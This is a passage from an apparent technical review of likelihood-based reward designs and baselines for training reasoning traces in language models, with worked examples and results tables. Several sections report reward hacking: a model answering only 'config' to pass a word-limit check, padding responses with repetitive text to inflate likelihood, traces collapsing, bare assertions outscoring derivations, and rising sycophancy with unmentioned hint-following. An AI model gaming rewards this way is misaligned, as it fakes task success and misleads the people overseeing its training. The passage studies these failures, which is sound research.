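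Their second hypothesis is that a model can reason inside its layers while it writes a long answer, so it needs no separate trace. A short answer has too few tokens for that. One could add, more simply, that the reward scores each token of the reference proof given all the earlier ones, and a proof is already a written-out derivation. By the third line, the model has been given two lines of correct reasoning, so a trace written beforehand can add little.

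### What a no-reasoning score would show

On Qwen's proofs, the log-probability reward rose from −1.18 to −1.02, but plotting a no-reasoning score beside it would show that the whole improvement came from better direct answering. The no-reasoning score would start above the reward, because the early traces made the answer less likely, and the two would meet as the traces vanished. Someone watching only the reward might conclude that the model was learning to reason.

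Subtracting the reference proof's no-trace score from the reward would not have prevented this. Suppose that score is −1.10 for one proof, and four traces for the same proof get the scores below.

| Trace length | Log-probability per token | Gain over no reasoning | RLOO advantage | Advantage with the limit at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | −1.30 | −0.20 | −0.113 | 0 |
| 250 | −1.24 | −0.14 | −0.033 | 0 |
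| 120 | −1.20 | −0.10 | +0.020 | 0 |
| 10 | −1.12 | −0.02 | +0.127 | 0 |

Every gain is negative, but RLOO computes the same advantages from the raw scores as from the gains, so the ten-token trace gets the highest advantage in both cases.

RLPR's limit at zero would change the outcome, as in the "Jupiter" example. All four traces would tie, and the push towards brevity would stop until some near-empty trace scored −1.09. That might delay or even avert a collapse. But the policy would learn nothing about how to write a trace for this proof, while the answer term, if the method has one, would keep improving the proof itself. No run in these experiments included the limit, so we don't know whether it would have prevented the traces from collapsing.

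### JEPO's longer training

One earlier study did get more out of reasoning on proofs. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, introduced JEPO (Jensen's evidence lower bound policy optimization), which scores a group of $G$ traces together:

$$\log \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z_i)$$

Each trace's advantage is this score minus the same score computed without that trace, and a second term trains the reference answer directly. If three traces give the answer a probability of 0.01 and a fourth gives it 0.37, the average is 0.10. Without the fourth trace, the average would be 0.01, so that trace gets an advantage of $\log 10$, or 2.3, and each of the others gets −0.26.

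JEPO takes the logarithm after averaging, so one confident mistake lowers the reward only slightly as long as another trace in the group succeeds. It should therefore encourage less hedging than a plain log-probability reward. Consistent with this, Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that JEPO with four traces per question had higher sampled accuracy than log-probability in all four short-answer settings, for example 42.6% against 36.4% for Qwen on MATH. The correctness reward still did much better, at 50.3%. On proofs, their JEPO runs also collapsed, to 14 tokens for Qwen and 34 for Llama.

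Tang and colleagues trained Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on 58,088 proofs. At both sizes, JEPO made held-out proofs more probable than ordinary supervised training did after the same number of passes through the data, and it levelled off at a better value. The researchers describe the traces as high-level outlines, so the traces had apparently not shrunk to nothing, but their lengths are not reported.

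Tang and colleagues used 64 or 128 questions per update and a learning rate of $4 \times 10^{-7}$, whereas the later study used 8 questions and a rate of $10^{-5}$. Kwiatkowski and colleagues add that the JEPO runs were about ten times as long and suggest that enough computing power might reproduce the gain. Collapse on long answers may thus result from short, fast training of small models, in which the policy shifts to short traces before longer ones have had time to improve.

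The JEPO result also has weaknesses. JEPO and supervised training were compared after equal passes through the data, but JEPO used more computing time because it generates four traces for each proof and supervised training generates none. Much of JEPO's improvement also came from its supervised term. Without it, the 70-billion-parameter model learned more slowly and levelled off at a worse likelihood. Supervised training alone still did worse than the combination, so the traces helped, but they may have done so only by putting varied text in front of each proof, which can reduce overfitting even if the text contains no reasoning. Scoring the trained JEPO model with its traces removed would help to test this. If the proofs were just as probable without a trace, the benefit would come from how the model was trained rather than from what it wrote before the proof. Tang and colleagues don't report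 this score and, like the later study, didn't grade any generated proofs.

They did find that, on a mixed set of mathematics problems, a 70-billion-parameter model trained with a correctness reward became more accurate while the reference answers became no more probable on the test set. The checker accepted any equivalent expression, and the model had presumably learned to write equivalents other than the reference answer. On long answers, where likelihood is often the only measure, it can miss progress as well as exaggerate it.

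### Rewarding the likelihood of the model's own text

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) provides a much plainer case of likelihood inflation, with a different kind of reward. The paper studies requests with added constraints that a program can check, such as a limit on repeated words. Models trained only on the checker learn to satisfy the constraint and neglect the request. In one example, the user asked for an explanation of some code without any word being used more than five times. The trained model replied with only the word "config" and passed the check.

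To restore some attention to the request, they tried a likelihood bonus. The bonus is the average log-probability that a frozen copy of the initial model assigns to the tokens of the trained model's response, given the request without its constraints. It uses no reference answer. In RLPR, the scored text is fixed and the policy can influence only what comes before it, but here the policy writes the scored text itself.

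The policy can therefore easily cheat by adding predictable text. For example, if a 100-token answer averages −1.50 per token, appending 300 tokens of repetition that the frozen model scores at −0.20 each raises the average to about −0.53. The experiment with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model showed the same pattern. The quality scores are ratings out of 10 by a language-model judge.

| Training | Constraints met (%) | Quality | Log-likelihood | Tokens |
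|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Checker only | 41.4 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Checker and direct bonus | 36.8 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF | 28.8 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |
| CALIF without its lower bound | 43.0 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without its upper bound | 30.7 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |

With the direct bonus, likelihood rose sharply while quality halved. Only 18% of the two-token sequences in the responses were distinct, down from 71% before training. The bonus didn't cause the whole decline, since the checker alone had already lowered quality to 2.16. The bonus replaced short non-answers with long, repetitive ones.

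The bonus was also tiny compared with the checker's reward, which could reach 1. It was a tenth of the exponential of the average log-likelihood, and it grew from roughly 0.02 to 0.05. It probably had an influence partly because GRPO magnifies small differences in reward. When all eight responses to a prompt satisfy the same constraints, the checker gives them equal rewards, so only the bonus differs between them.

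### Two bounds in place of a subtraction

The remedy that Yoon and colleagues propose is CALIF (calibrated likelihood for instruction following). Before training, the initial model answers each prompt twice, once with the constraints and once without. The program scores both responses given the request alone, which yields a lower bound $\ell_0$ from the constrained response and an upper bound $\ell_1$ from the unconstrained one. During training, a response with likelihood $\ell$ and checker reward $v$ then receives

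$$r = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ v + 0.1 & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \text{ and } v > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > \ell_1 \end{cases}$$

A response that satisfies no constraint gets 0 throughout. Below the lower bound, the response fits the request less well than the model's answers did before training, so it forfeits the bonus. Above the upper bound, it is more predictable than the model's natural answer, which suggests inflation, and it forfeits everything. (If the lower bound happens to exceed the upper one, the program pays the checker's reward up to $\ell_1$ and nothing beyond it.)

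In the ablation, removing the lower bound returned the model to terse responses like those the checker alone produces. Without the upper bound, responses grew longer and more predictable, and quality fell to 3.51. With both bounds, quality held steady, but the share of constraints met rose by only 6.6 points, about a third of the gain from the checker alone. A stronger penalty for drifting from the initial model gave a worse tradeoff, since only 23.0% of responses met their constraints at the strength that restored quality to 3.98.

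The bounds are the same for all of a prompt's rollouts, just like RLPR's no-reasoning score. They affect a group-relative update because responses on different sides of a bound receive different rewards. Suppose four responses all satisfy their constraints, so $v$ is 1, and the bounds are −1.5 and −1.0.

| Response | Log-likelihood | GRPO advantage from likelihood | CALIF reward | GRPO advantage from CALIF |
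|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse non-answer | −3.0 | −1.62 | 1.0 | 0.43 |
| Proper answer | −1.4 | 0.11 | 1.1 | 0.65 |
| Proper answer | −1.1 | 0.43 | 1.1 | 0.65 |
| Repetitive text | −0.5 | 1.08 | 0 | −1.73 |

Rewarding likelihood itself favours the repetitive text. Subtracting $\ell_0$ first would not change the third column. CALIF ranks the repetitive text last, but the zero lowers the group's mean enough to give even the terse non-answer a positive advantage.

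RLPR's limit at zero still has an effect after the group mean is subtracted, for the same reason, but it can only make traces tie. CALIF's ceiling can reverse the order of two responses because it gives a smaller reward for a higher score.

A ceiling makes sense when the policy writes the scored text, because beyond a certain point more predictable prose is not better prose. It would be hard to justify for a reference answer. On the handshake question, a ceiling of 0.90 would remove the reward both for the bare assertion that scored 0.98 and for a careful derivation that left no doubt about the answer and scored 0.99. Repetition is also a much less direct exploit with a reference answer, because the policy doesn't write the answer and so can't lengthen or simplify it.

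## Other baselines and what each one isolates

CALIF's bounds and RLPR's no-reasoning score are the same for every rollout of a question, but a method can also give each rollout its own baseline. If rollout $i$ has score $r_i$ and baseline $b_i$, subtracting the group's mean reward leaves

$$(r_i - b_i) - (\bar r - \bar b) = (r_i - \bar r) - (b_i - \bar b)$$

A baseline affects the comparison only through $b_i - \bar b$, its difference from the group's average baseline. For RLPR's no-reasoning score, that difference is zero. Whether another baseline does better depends on what it keeps fixed when it removes or alters the reasoning, and on whether its value varies between rollouts.

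### A slower copy of the model

A team at the chipmaker NVIDIA, Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, applied a likelihood reward to ordinary text, without questions or reference answers. The training program picks one random token $w$ in each document, and the policy writes a thought $z$ after reading $x$, the text before that token. The reward is

$$r = \log \pi_\theta(w \mid x, z) - \log \pi_\phi(w \mid x)$$

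The second term comes from a copy of the model that predicts the same token without a thought. After every update, the copy's parameters $\phi$ move slightly towards the policy's:

$$\phi \leftarrow 0.999\,\phi + 0.001\,\theta$$

Hatamizadeh and colleagues chose this lag to reduce reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without getting better at the task. They argue that the policy would drift too far from a frozen copy for the comparison to be useful, and that without any lag the log ratio would shrink towards zero and encourage degenerate strategies.

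The lag also changes what the reward measures, because the two terms differ in the version of the model as well as in whether there is a thought. Suppose the policy gives the next token a probability of 0.50 after a thought and 0.48 without one, while the older copy gives it 0.40 without one. The reward is $\log(0.50/0.40) = 0.22$. The thought accounts for 0.04 of that, and the other 0.18 comes from the policy's improvement at predicting without a thought.

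None of this reaches the update, however. For each chosen token, the policy samples $G$ thoughts, 16 in the main runs, and the advantage of thought $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{G}{G-1}\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

This equals the RLOO advantage. All the thoughts in a group share the same text, next token and copy of the model, so the second term of the reward cancels. The copy appears nowhere else in the training loss, so by these equations the policy would learn the same thing if the program never ran the copy.

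An example in the paper's appendix makes the cancellation easy to check. Four thoughts earn rewards of −0.80, −0.60, −0.50 and −0.30, so they all predict the token worse than the copy does. Their advantages are −0.33, −0.07, 0.07 and 0.33. If the copy's log-probability is −1.0, the raw scores are −1.80, −1.60, −1.50 and −1.30, which give the same advantages. Hatamizadeh and colleagues use the example to defend reinforcing the least harmful thought when all four do harm. They correctly describe this as an unbiased step towards a higher average reward. They also write that the copy prevents artificial reward inflation because it catches up with any spurious gain. That is true of the reward plotted during training, but the copy doesn't affect which thoughts the update reinforces.

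They also respond to the worry that a model could game the reward by making its own baseline worse. They argue that the copy can degrade only after the policy does, which the reward's first term would penalise immediately. This argument isn't conclusive, since a policy could get worse at direct prediction while still predicting well after a thought. The cancellation is a better answer, because a lower baseline gives no thought an advantage over another.

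A test of four update rates is close to an ablation. The second column below gives the share of the starting model that remains in the copy after 200 updates, the length of several of the paper's shorter runs. This share is the update rate raised to the 200th power.

| Update rate | Starting model left after 200 updates | Mathematics average | Science average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 13% | 45.20 | 36.31 |
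| 0.995 | 37% | 45.18 | 37.36 |
| 0.999 | 82% | 45.98 | 37.38 |
| 0.9995 | 90% | 45.64 | 36.84 |

Hatamizadeh and colleagues see a bell-shaped curve that peaks at 0.999. But under their equations, the four runs differ only by chance, unless the code uses the copy in a way the paper doesn't describe. If the differences are due to chance, the table measures how much repeated runs vary, with standard deviations of about 0.4 and 0.5 points. The scores in the table are averages over several benchmarks, so scores on a single benchmark, like those in RLPR's ablation, probably vary more.

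On a set of mathematics and science benchmarks, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 30.3 before training, 36.0 after RLP and 30.9 after ordinary continued pretraining on the same text. After identical further training, the three models reached 39.3, 42.5 and 39.9. Because generating thoughts takes a lot of computing power, a fairer comparison gave ordinary pretraining about 35 times as much text. It still averaged 38.0, against 43.4 for RLP. These results support rewarding thoughts by likelihood, but they can't show whether subtracting the baseline helps, because the baseline cancels out.

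A thought can still earn a high reward by listing words that are likely to come next. This is arguably a success for a model learning to predict text, but it doesn't have to involve any reasoning.

### Ratios and ranks

VR-CLI, a method for story generation, rewards relative improvement over the baseline. If $P_0$ is the perplexity of the reference text without reasoning and $P_z$ its perplexity after a trace, the relative improvement is

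$$r = 1 - \frac{P_z}{P_0}$$

Dividing by a shared baseline scales every reward difference within a group by the same factor. GRPO cancels that factor when it divides by the standard deviation, but RLOO does not. Suppose one passage has a baseline perplexity of 8, which two traces lower to 6 and 4, and another has a baseline of 4, which two traces lower to 3 and 2. With plain perplexity as a penalty, the RLOO advantages are ±2 for the first passage and ±1 for the second. With relative improvement, they are ±0.25 for both. Under RLOO, the baseline changes how much each passage counts but not which trace gets the higher reward. A trace that lists the names and vocabulary likely to appear in a passage would get a higher reward with or without the baseline.

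*NOVER* goes further and replaces perplexities with ranks, which removes their level and scale. This protects training from a single extreme score, but it also magnifies trivial differences. For example, if four traces have perplexities of 1.30, 1.31, 1.32 and 3.00, GRPO with negative perplexity as the reward gives them advantages of 0.59, 0.58, 0.56 and −1.73. With evenly spaced ranks, the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, so the update discourages the third trace even though it is practically as good as the first. Ranking also doesn't correct for a trace that scores well by priming the reference's wording, because it preserves the order of the scores.

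### Another model's success rate

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *R2IF*, train models for function calling, where a model turns a request into a precise command for a software tool. They give the trace to a second model, which they call the student, and let it write several commands of its own. Part of the reward is

$$r = v(z \mid x) - v_{\text{base}}(x)$$

where $v(z \mid x)$ is the share of the student's commands that are correct after the trace, and $v_{\text{base}}(x)$ is its success rate without the trace, computed in advance.

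The baseline is one stored number per request, so it cancels in GRPO just as RLPR's does. The score differs from RLPR's because the student has to produce a working command. Making one particular string slightly more probable therefore doesn't raise a trace's score. A trace that only the policy can use doesn't score well either. But the student can copy, so a trace that simply states the right command may score as well as one that works it out. The score is also noisy. If the student's true success rate is 60% and it writes eight commands, the measured rate has a standard error of 17 percentage points.

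The subtraction does matter when Cheng and colleagues use the same quantity to evaluate finished models, because evaluation has no group mean to cancel the baseline. Subtracting it shows whether a model's traces help or hurt the student. Traces from a trained Llama model with 3 billion parameters raised the student's success rate by 5 points on average, while traces from rival training methods lowered it.

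On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, this Llama model scored 72.2 with the full method and 64.3 with a plain correctness reward. The full method raised the scores of the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models by 1.0 and 1.5 points, and lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score by 2.3. The full method also rewards traces for explaining each setting in the command, so these differences don't isolate the student's contribution.

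### Credit for each step

The no-reasoning score can also serve as the starting point of a curve. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut a trace into steps of roughly equal length and measure $\ell_k$, the average log-probability of the reference answer's tokens after $k$ steps. The value $\ell_0$ comes from the question alone. Step $k$ earns

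$$\Delta_k = \max\Big(0,\ \ell_k - \max_{j<k} \ell_j\Big)$$

A step gets credit only if it makes the answer more probable than it was at any earlier point. When a correct response is longer than the group's median correct response, the method also spreads a length penalty over the response's steps, putting most of it on the steps that helped least.

Suppose the answer to the handshake question, "66", has a probability of 0.10 before any reasoning. In the first step, the model notes that each of twelve people shakes eleven hands. In the second, it digresses to express a doubt, and in the third, it multiplies the two numbers and halves the result. The response has 300 tokens, and the median is 200. With both of the method's strength settings at 1, the total penalty is 0.5.

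| Step | Probability of "66" afterwards | Credit | Share of penalty | Step reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each person shakes 11 hands | 0.30 | 1.10 | 16% | 1.02 |
| Doubt | 0.20 | 0 | 73% | −0.36 |
| 12 × 11 ÷ 2 = 66 | 0.85 | 1.04 | 11% | 0.98 |

The third step gets credit for the rise from 0.30 to 0.85. The rise from 0.20 to 0.30 just reverses the drop caused by the doubt, so it gets no credit.

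The credits add up to 2.14, which is $\log(0.85/0.10)$. In general, their sum is the trace's best score minus the no-reasoning score, so the method divides the whole trace's log-probability gain among its steps. Lowering the no-reasoning probability from 0.10 to 0.05 would add 0.69 to the first step's credit without changing the later steps' credits. Subtracting an average over all steps doesn't cancel this change because it affects only one step. After the first step, the effective baseline is the best score so far in the same trace, which does vary between rollouts.

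That makes the method good at finding digressions, but it still rewards bare assertions. If the first step is "The answer is obviously 66" and it raises the probability to 0.98, that step earns 2.28, more than the whole derivation earns. Any derivation after that could earn at most another 0.02 and would incur most of any length penalty.

Li and colleagues limit the damage by giving step credit only to responses with a correct final answer, which requires a checker. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 47.7% to 53.4% while responses shrank from 9,775 tokens to 3,486. Only 4% of steps had a gain above 0.5, which they take as a sign of redundancy. Some of the remaining steps may have been checks that confirmed a correct result. Such a check adds almost nothing to a probability that is already high, but it could prevent an error on another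 question.

### Masking part of the trace

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *P2S*, score a partial trace by how well it leads into a different trace that reaches the right answer. To get this model trace, they show the policy both the question and the reference answer, sample several candidates, and keep the well-formed one after which the reference answer is most probable. If $p_i$ is the first $i$ steps of a rollout's trace and $s_t$ is the model trace from its step $t$ onwards, the reward for step $i$ is

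$$r_i = \max_t \big[\log \pi_\theta(s_t \mid x, p_i) - \log \pi_\theta(s_t \mid x, p_{\text{masked}})\big]$$

The baseline uses the same question and the same remainder of the model trace but masks the rollout's own text, though it isn't entirely clear how much of it. If the mask covers all of $p_i$, the baseline can reflect little more than the length of the partial trace. But Zhong and colleagues interpret the result as the information gained from the last step, given the earlier ones, which would fit a mask over that step alone. Each rollout's baseline would then depend on its earlier steps.

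Even a fully shared baseline would affect this reward, because the program subtracts it before choosing the best remainder. The example below uses log-probabilities for a long and a short remainder.

| Text before the remainder | Long remainder | Short remainder | Best raw score | Best gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | −40 | −6 | | |
| Rollout A | −30 | −5 | −5 | 10 |
| Rollout B | −38 | −2 | −2 | 4 |

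B has the higher raw score but A has the larger gain, so here, unlike in RLPR, the subtraction can reverse the order of two rollouts. The new order isn't obviously better, since a long remainder can gain more log-probability simply because it has more tokens.

The last step of each trace gets the plain log-probability of the reference answer, without a baseline. Zhong and colleagues average the step rewards, weighting later steps somewhat more, and use the result only when no rollout in the group has a correct answer. They give malformed responses a fixed −1, intended as a heavy penalty, but it may not be one under the formula as written. If four steps gain 0.5 each and the reference answer then has a log-probability of −12, the weighted average is about −2.2, so this well-formed response would score lower than a malformed one.

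The choice of model trace is another weak point. The method picks the candidate that makes the reference answer most probable, which favours "The answer is obviously 66" over a careful derivation. The policy has also seen the answer before it writes the candidates. Rollouts may therefore earn rewards for resembling a rationalisation. Zhong and colleagues report better results than strong competing methods on reading comprehension and medical questions, but those results are for the whole method and give little evidence about the mask's effect.

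### Keeping the words and changing the order

All the baselines so far remove text, so a trace can beat them with useful vocabulary or a stated answer. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, keep the text and shuffle its lines instead. Let $\ell(z)$ be the average log-probability that a frozen copy of the initial model gives the tokens of the policy's own answer after the trace $z$. The score is

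$$F = \ell(z) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell(\tilde z_j)$$

where $\tilde z_1, \dots, \tilde z_M$ are shuffled versions of the same trace. They use two shuffles per trace, require each to differ substantially from the original order, and leave out traces with fewer than four lines. The baseline comes from the rollout's own words, so it differs between rollouts and does not cancel.

Yu, Chen and colleagues chose it partly for that reason. They rejected tests that replace the trace with filler or other reasoning, because the comparison text would be unrelated to the original trace. They argue that under GRPO, the remaining differences between rollouts would then mostly reflect the final answers. Each question in their experiments has a single correct answer, so such a baseline would be nearly the same for all correct rollouts. RLPR's no-reasoning score has the same weakness to a greater degree.

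The method then ranks the correct rollouts in a group by this score and adds between −0.3 and 0.3 to their rewards. Incorrect rollouts don't get this adjustment. The next example applies this to three correct responses to the handshake question.

| Trace | Probability of "66" in order | Probability when shuffled | Score | Added reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asserts "66" in every line | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 | −0.3 |
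| Derives 66 step by step | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Makes and withdraws several wrong guesses, then gives 66 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.94 | 0.3 |

The derivation now outscores the bare assertion, which no shared baseline could achieve. But the third trace outscores both, because shuffling its lines separates the wrong guesses from their retractions. The score measures dependence on order, and a policy can create order dependence without reasoning well. The score can also undervalue good reasoning. A trace that collects four independent facts works in any order, so it would score close to zero.

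To test how much their shuffling-based score depends on content, Yu, Chen and colleagues inserted a sentence that gives away the answer at different points in a trace. Their score stayed between 0.07 and 0.12, while a score based on cutting the trace short ranged from 0.25 to 0.68 and one based on inserting errors ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. They conclude that their score is far less sensitive. But the scores have different units. In relative terms, the highest value is 1.7 times the lowest for shuffling, 2.7 times for cutting and 1.5 times for inserting errors.

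Yu, Chen and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on two kinds of puzzle and tested it on five other kinds.

| Reward added to correctness | Accuracy on new puzzles (%) | Average trace length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8 | 1,890 |
| Change in the answer when the trace is cut | 34.2 | 350 |
| Change in the answer's probability when the trace is cut | 34.2 | 316 |
| Change in the answer after inserted errors | 43.0 | 754 |
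| Shuffled lines (CRoS) | 46.8 | 1,762 |

Both rewards based on cutting include a cut that removes the entire trace, so one of their comparisons is with no reasoning. They led to much shorter traces and lower accuracy. The proposed explanation is that a policy can make its answer unstable under cuts by writing less useful text and partly guessing. Some of the harm may come from the weighting, since these rewards could change the total by up to 1, while the shuffling reward could change it by only 0.3. The smaller weight was tested only on the reward based on inserted errors, which did worse with it.

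The advantage of shuffling is also smaller than the table suggests. With 500 test problems per puzzle type instead of 100, accuracy was 44.9% for CRoS and 43.6% for the correctness reward, so the lead fell from 5.0 points to 1.3. The lead averaged 1.7 points over five levels of difficulty. It averaged 3.0 points for a 12-billion-parameter model, measured on the smaller test sets.

CRoS also made models more likely to mention a misleading hint in the trace when it changed their answer. They did so in 34.0% of cases, compared with 18.8% after training on correctness alone. However, the rate of sycophancy, meaning how often models followed such hints, rose from 13.9% to 21.8%. If both rates refer to roughly the same questions, the share on which the model followed a hint without mentioning it also rose, from about 11% to 14%. The CRoS model also declined to answer less often on three tests of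 questions that a model should decline. Yu, Chen and colleagues suggest that a model that relies more on its trace also relies more on any misleading material that gets into it.

CRoS can't directly replace RLPR's baseline, because it needs a checker to find the correct rollouts. One could apply the shuffling to the reference answer's probability instead, but nobody seems to have tested that. It would also take more compute, since two shuffles for each of eight rollouts add 16 scoring runs per question, while RLPR's baseline adds only one.

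| Design | What it removes | Does the baseline cancel within a group? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLPR: score without reasoning | How probable the answer already was | Yes, apart from the limit at zero and possibly the filter | One run without it, 2.7 and 2.4 points lower |
| RLP: older copy without a thought | How predictable the next token already was | Yes | Four update rates, about 1 point apart |
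| VR-CLI: relative improvement | Differences in scale between texts | Yes under GRPO; under RLOO it sets each text's weight | Arithmetic |
| *NOVER*: ranks | Level and scale of the perplexities | Yes, a shared baseline can't change ranks | Arithmetic |
| R2IF: student's usual success rate | How often the student succeeds anyway | Yes | Whole method, from 2.3 points worse to 8.0 better than correctness alone |
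| Stepwise gain | Progress made earlier in the trace | No | Whole method, 5.7 points better with 64% fewer tokens |
| P2S: masked partial trace | How probable the rest of the model trace was without the masked text | No | Gains reported for the whole method |
| CRoS: shuffled lines | The effect of the words regardless of order | No | 5.0 points better than correctness alone, or 1.3 on a larger test |
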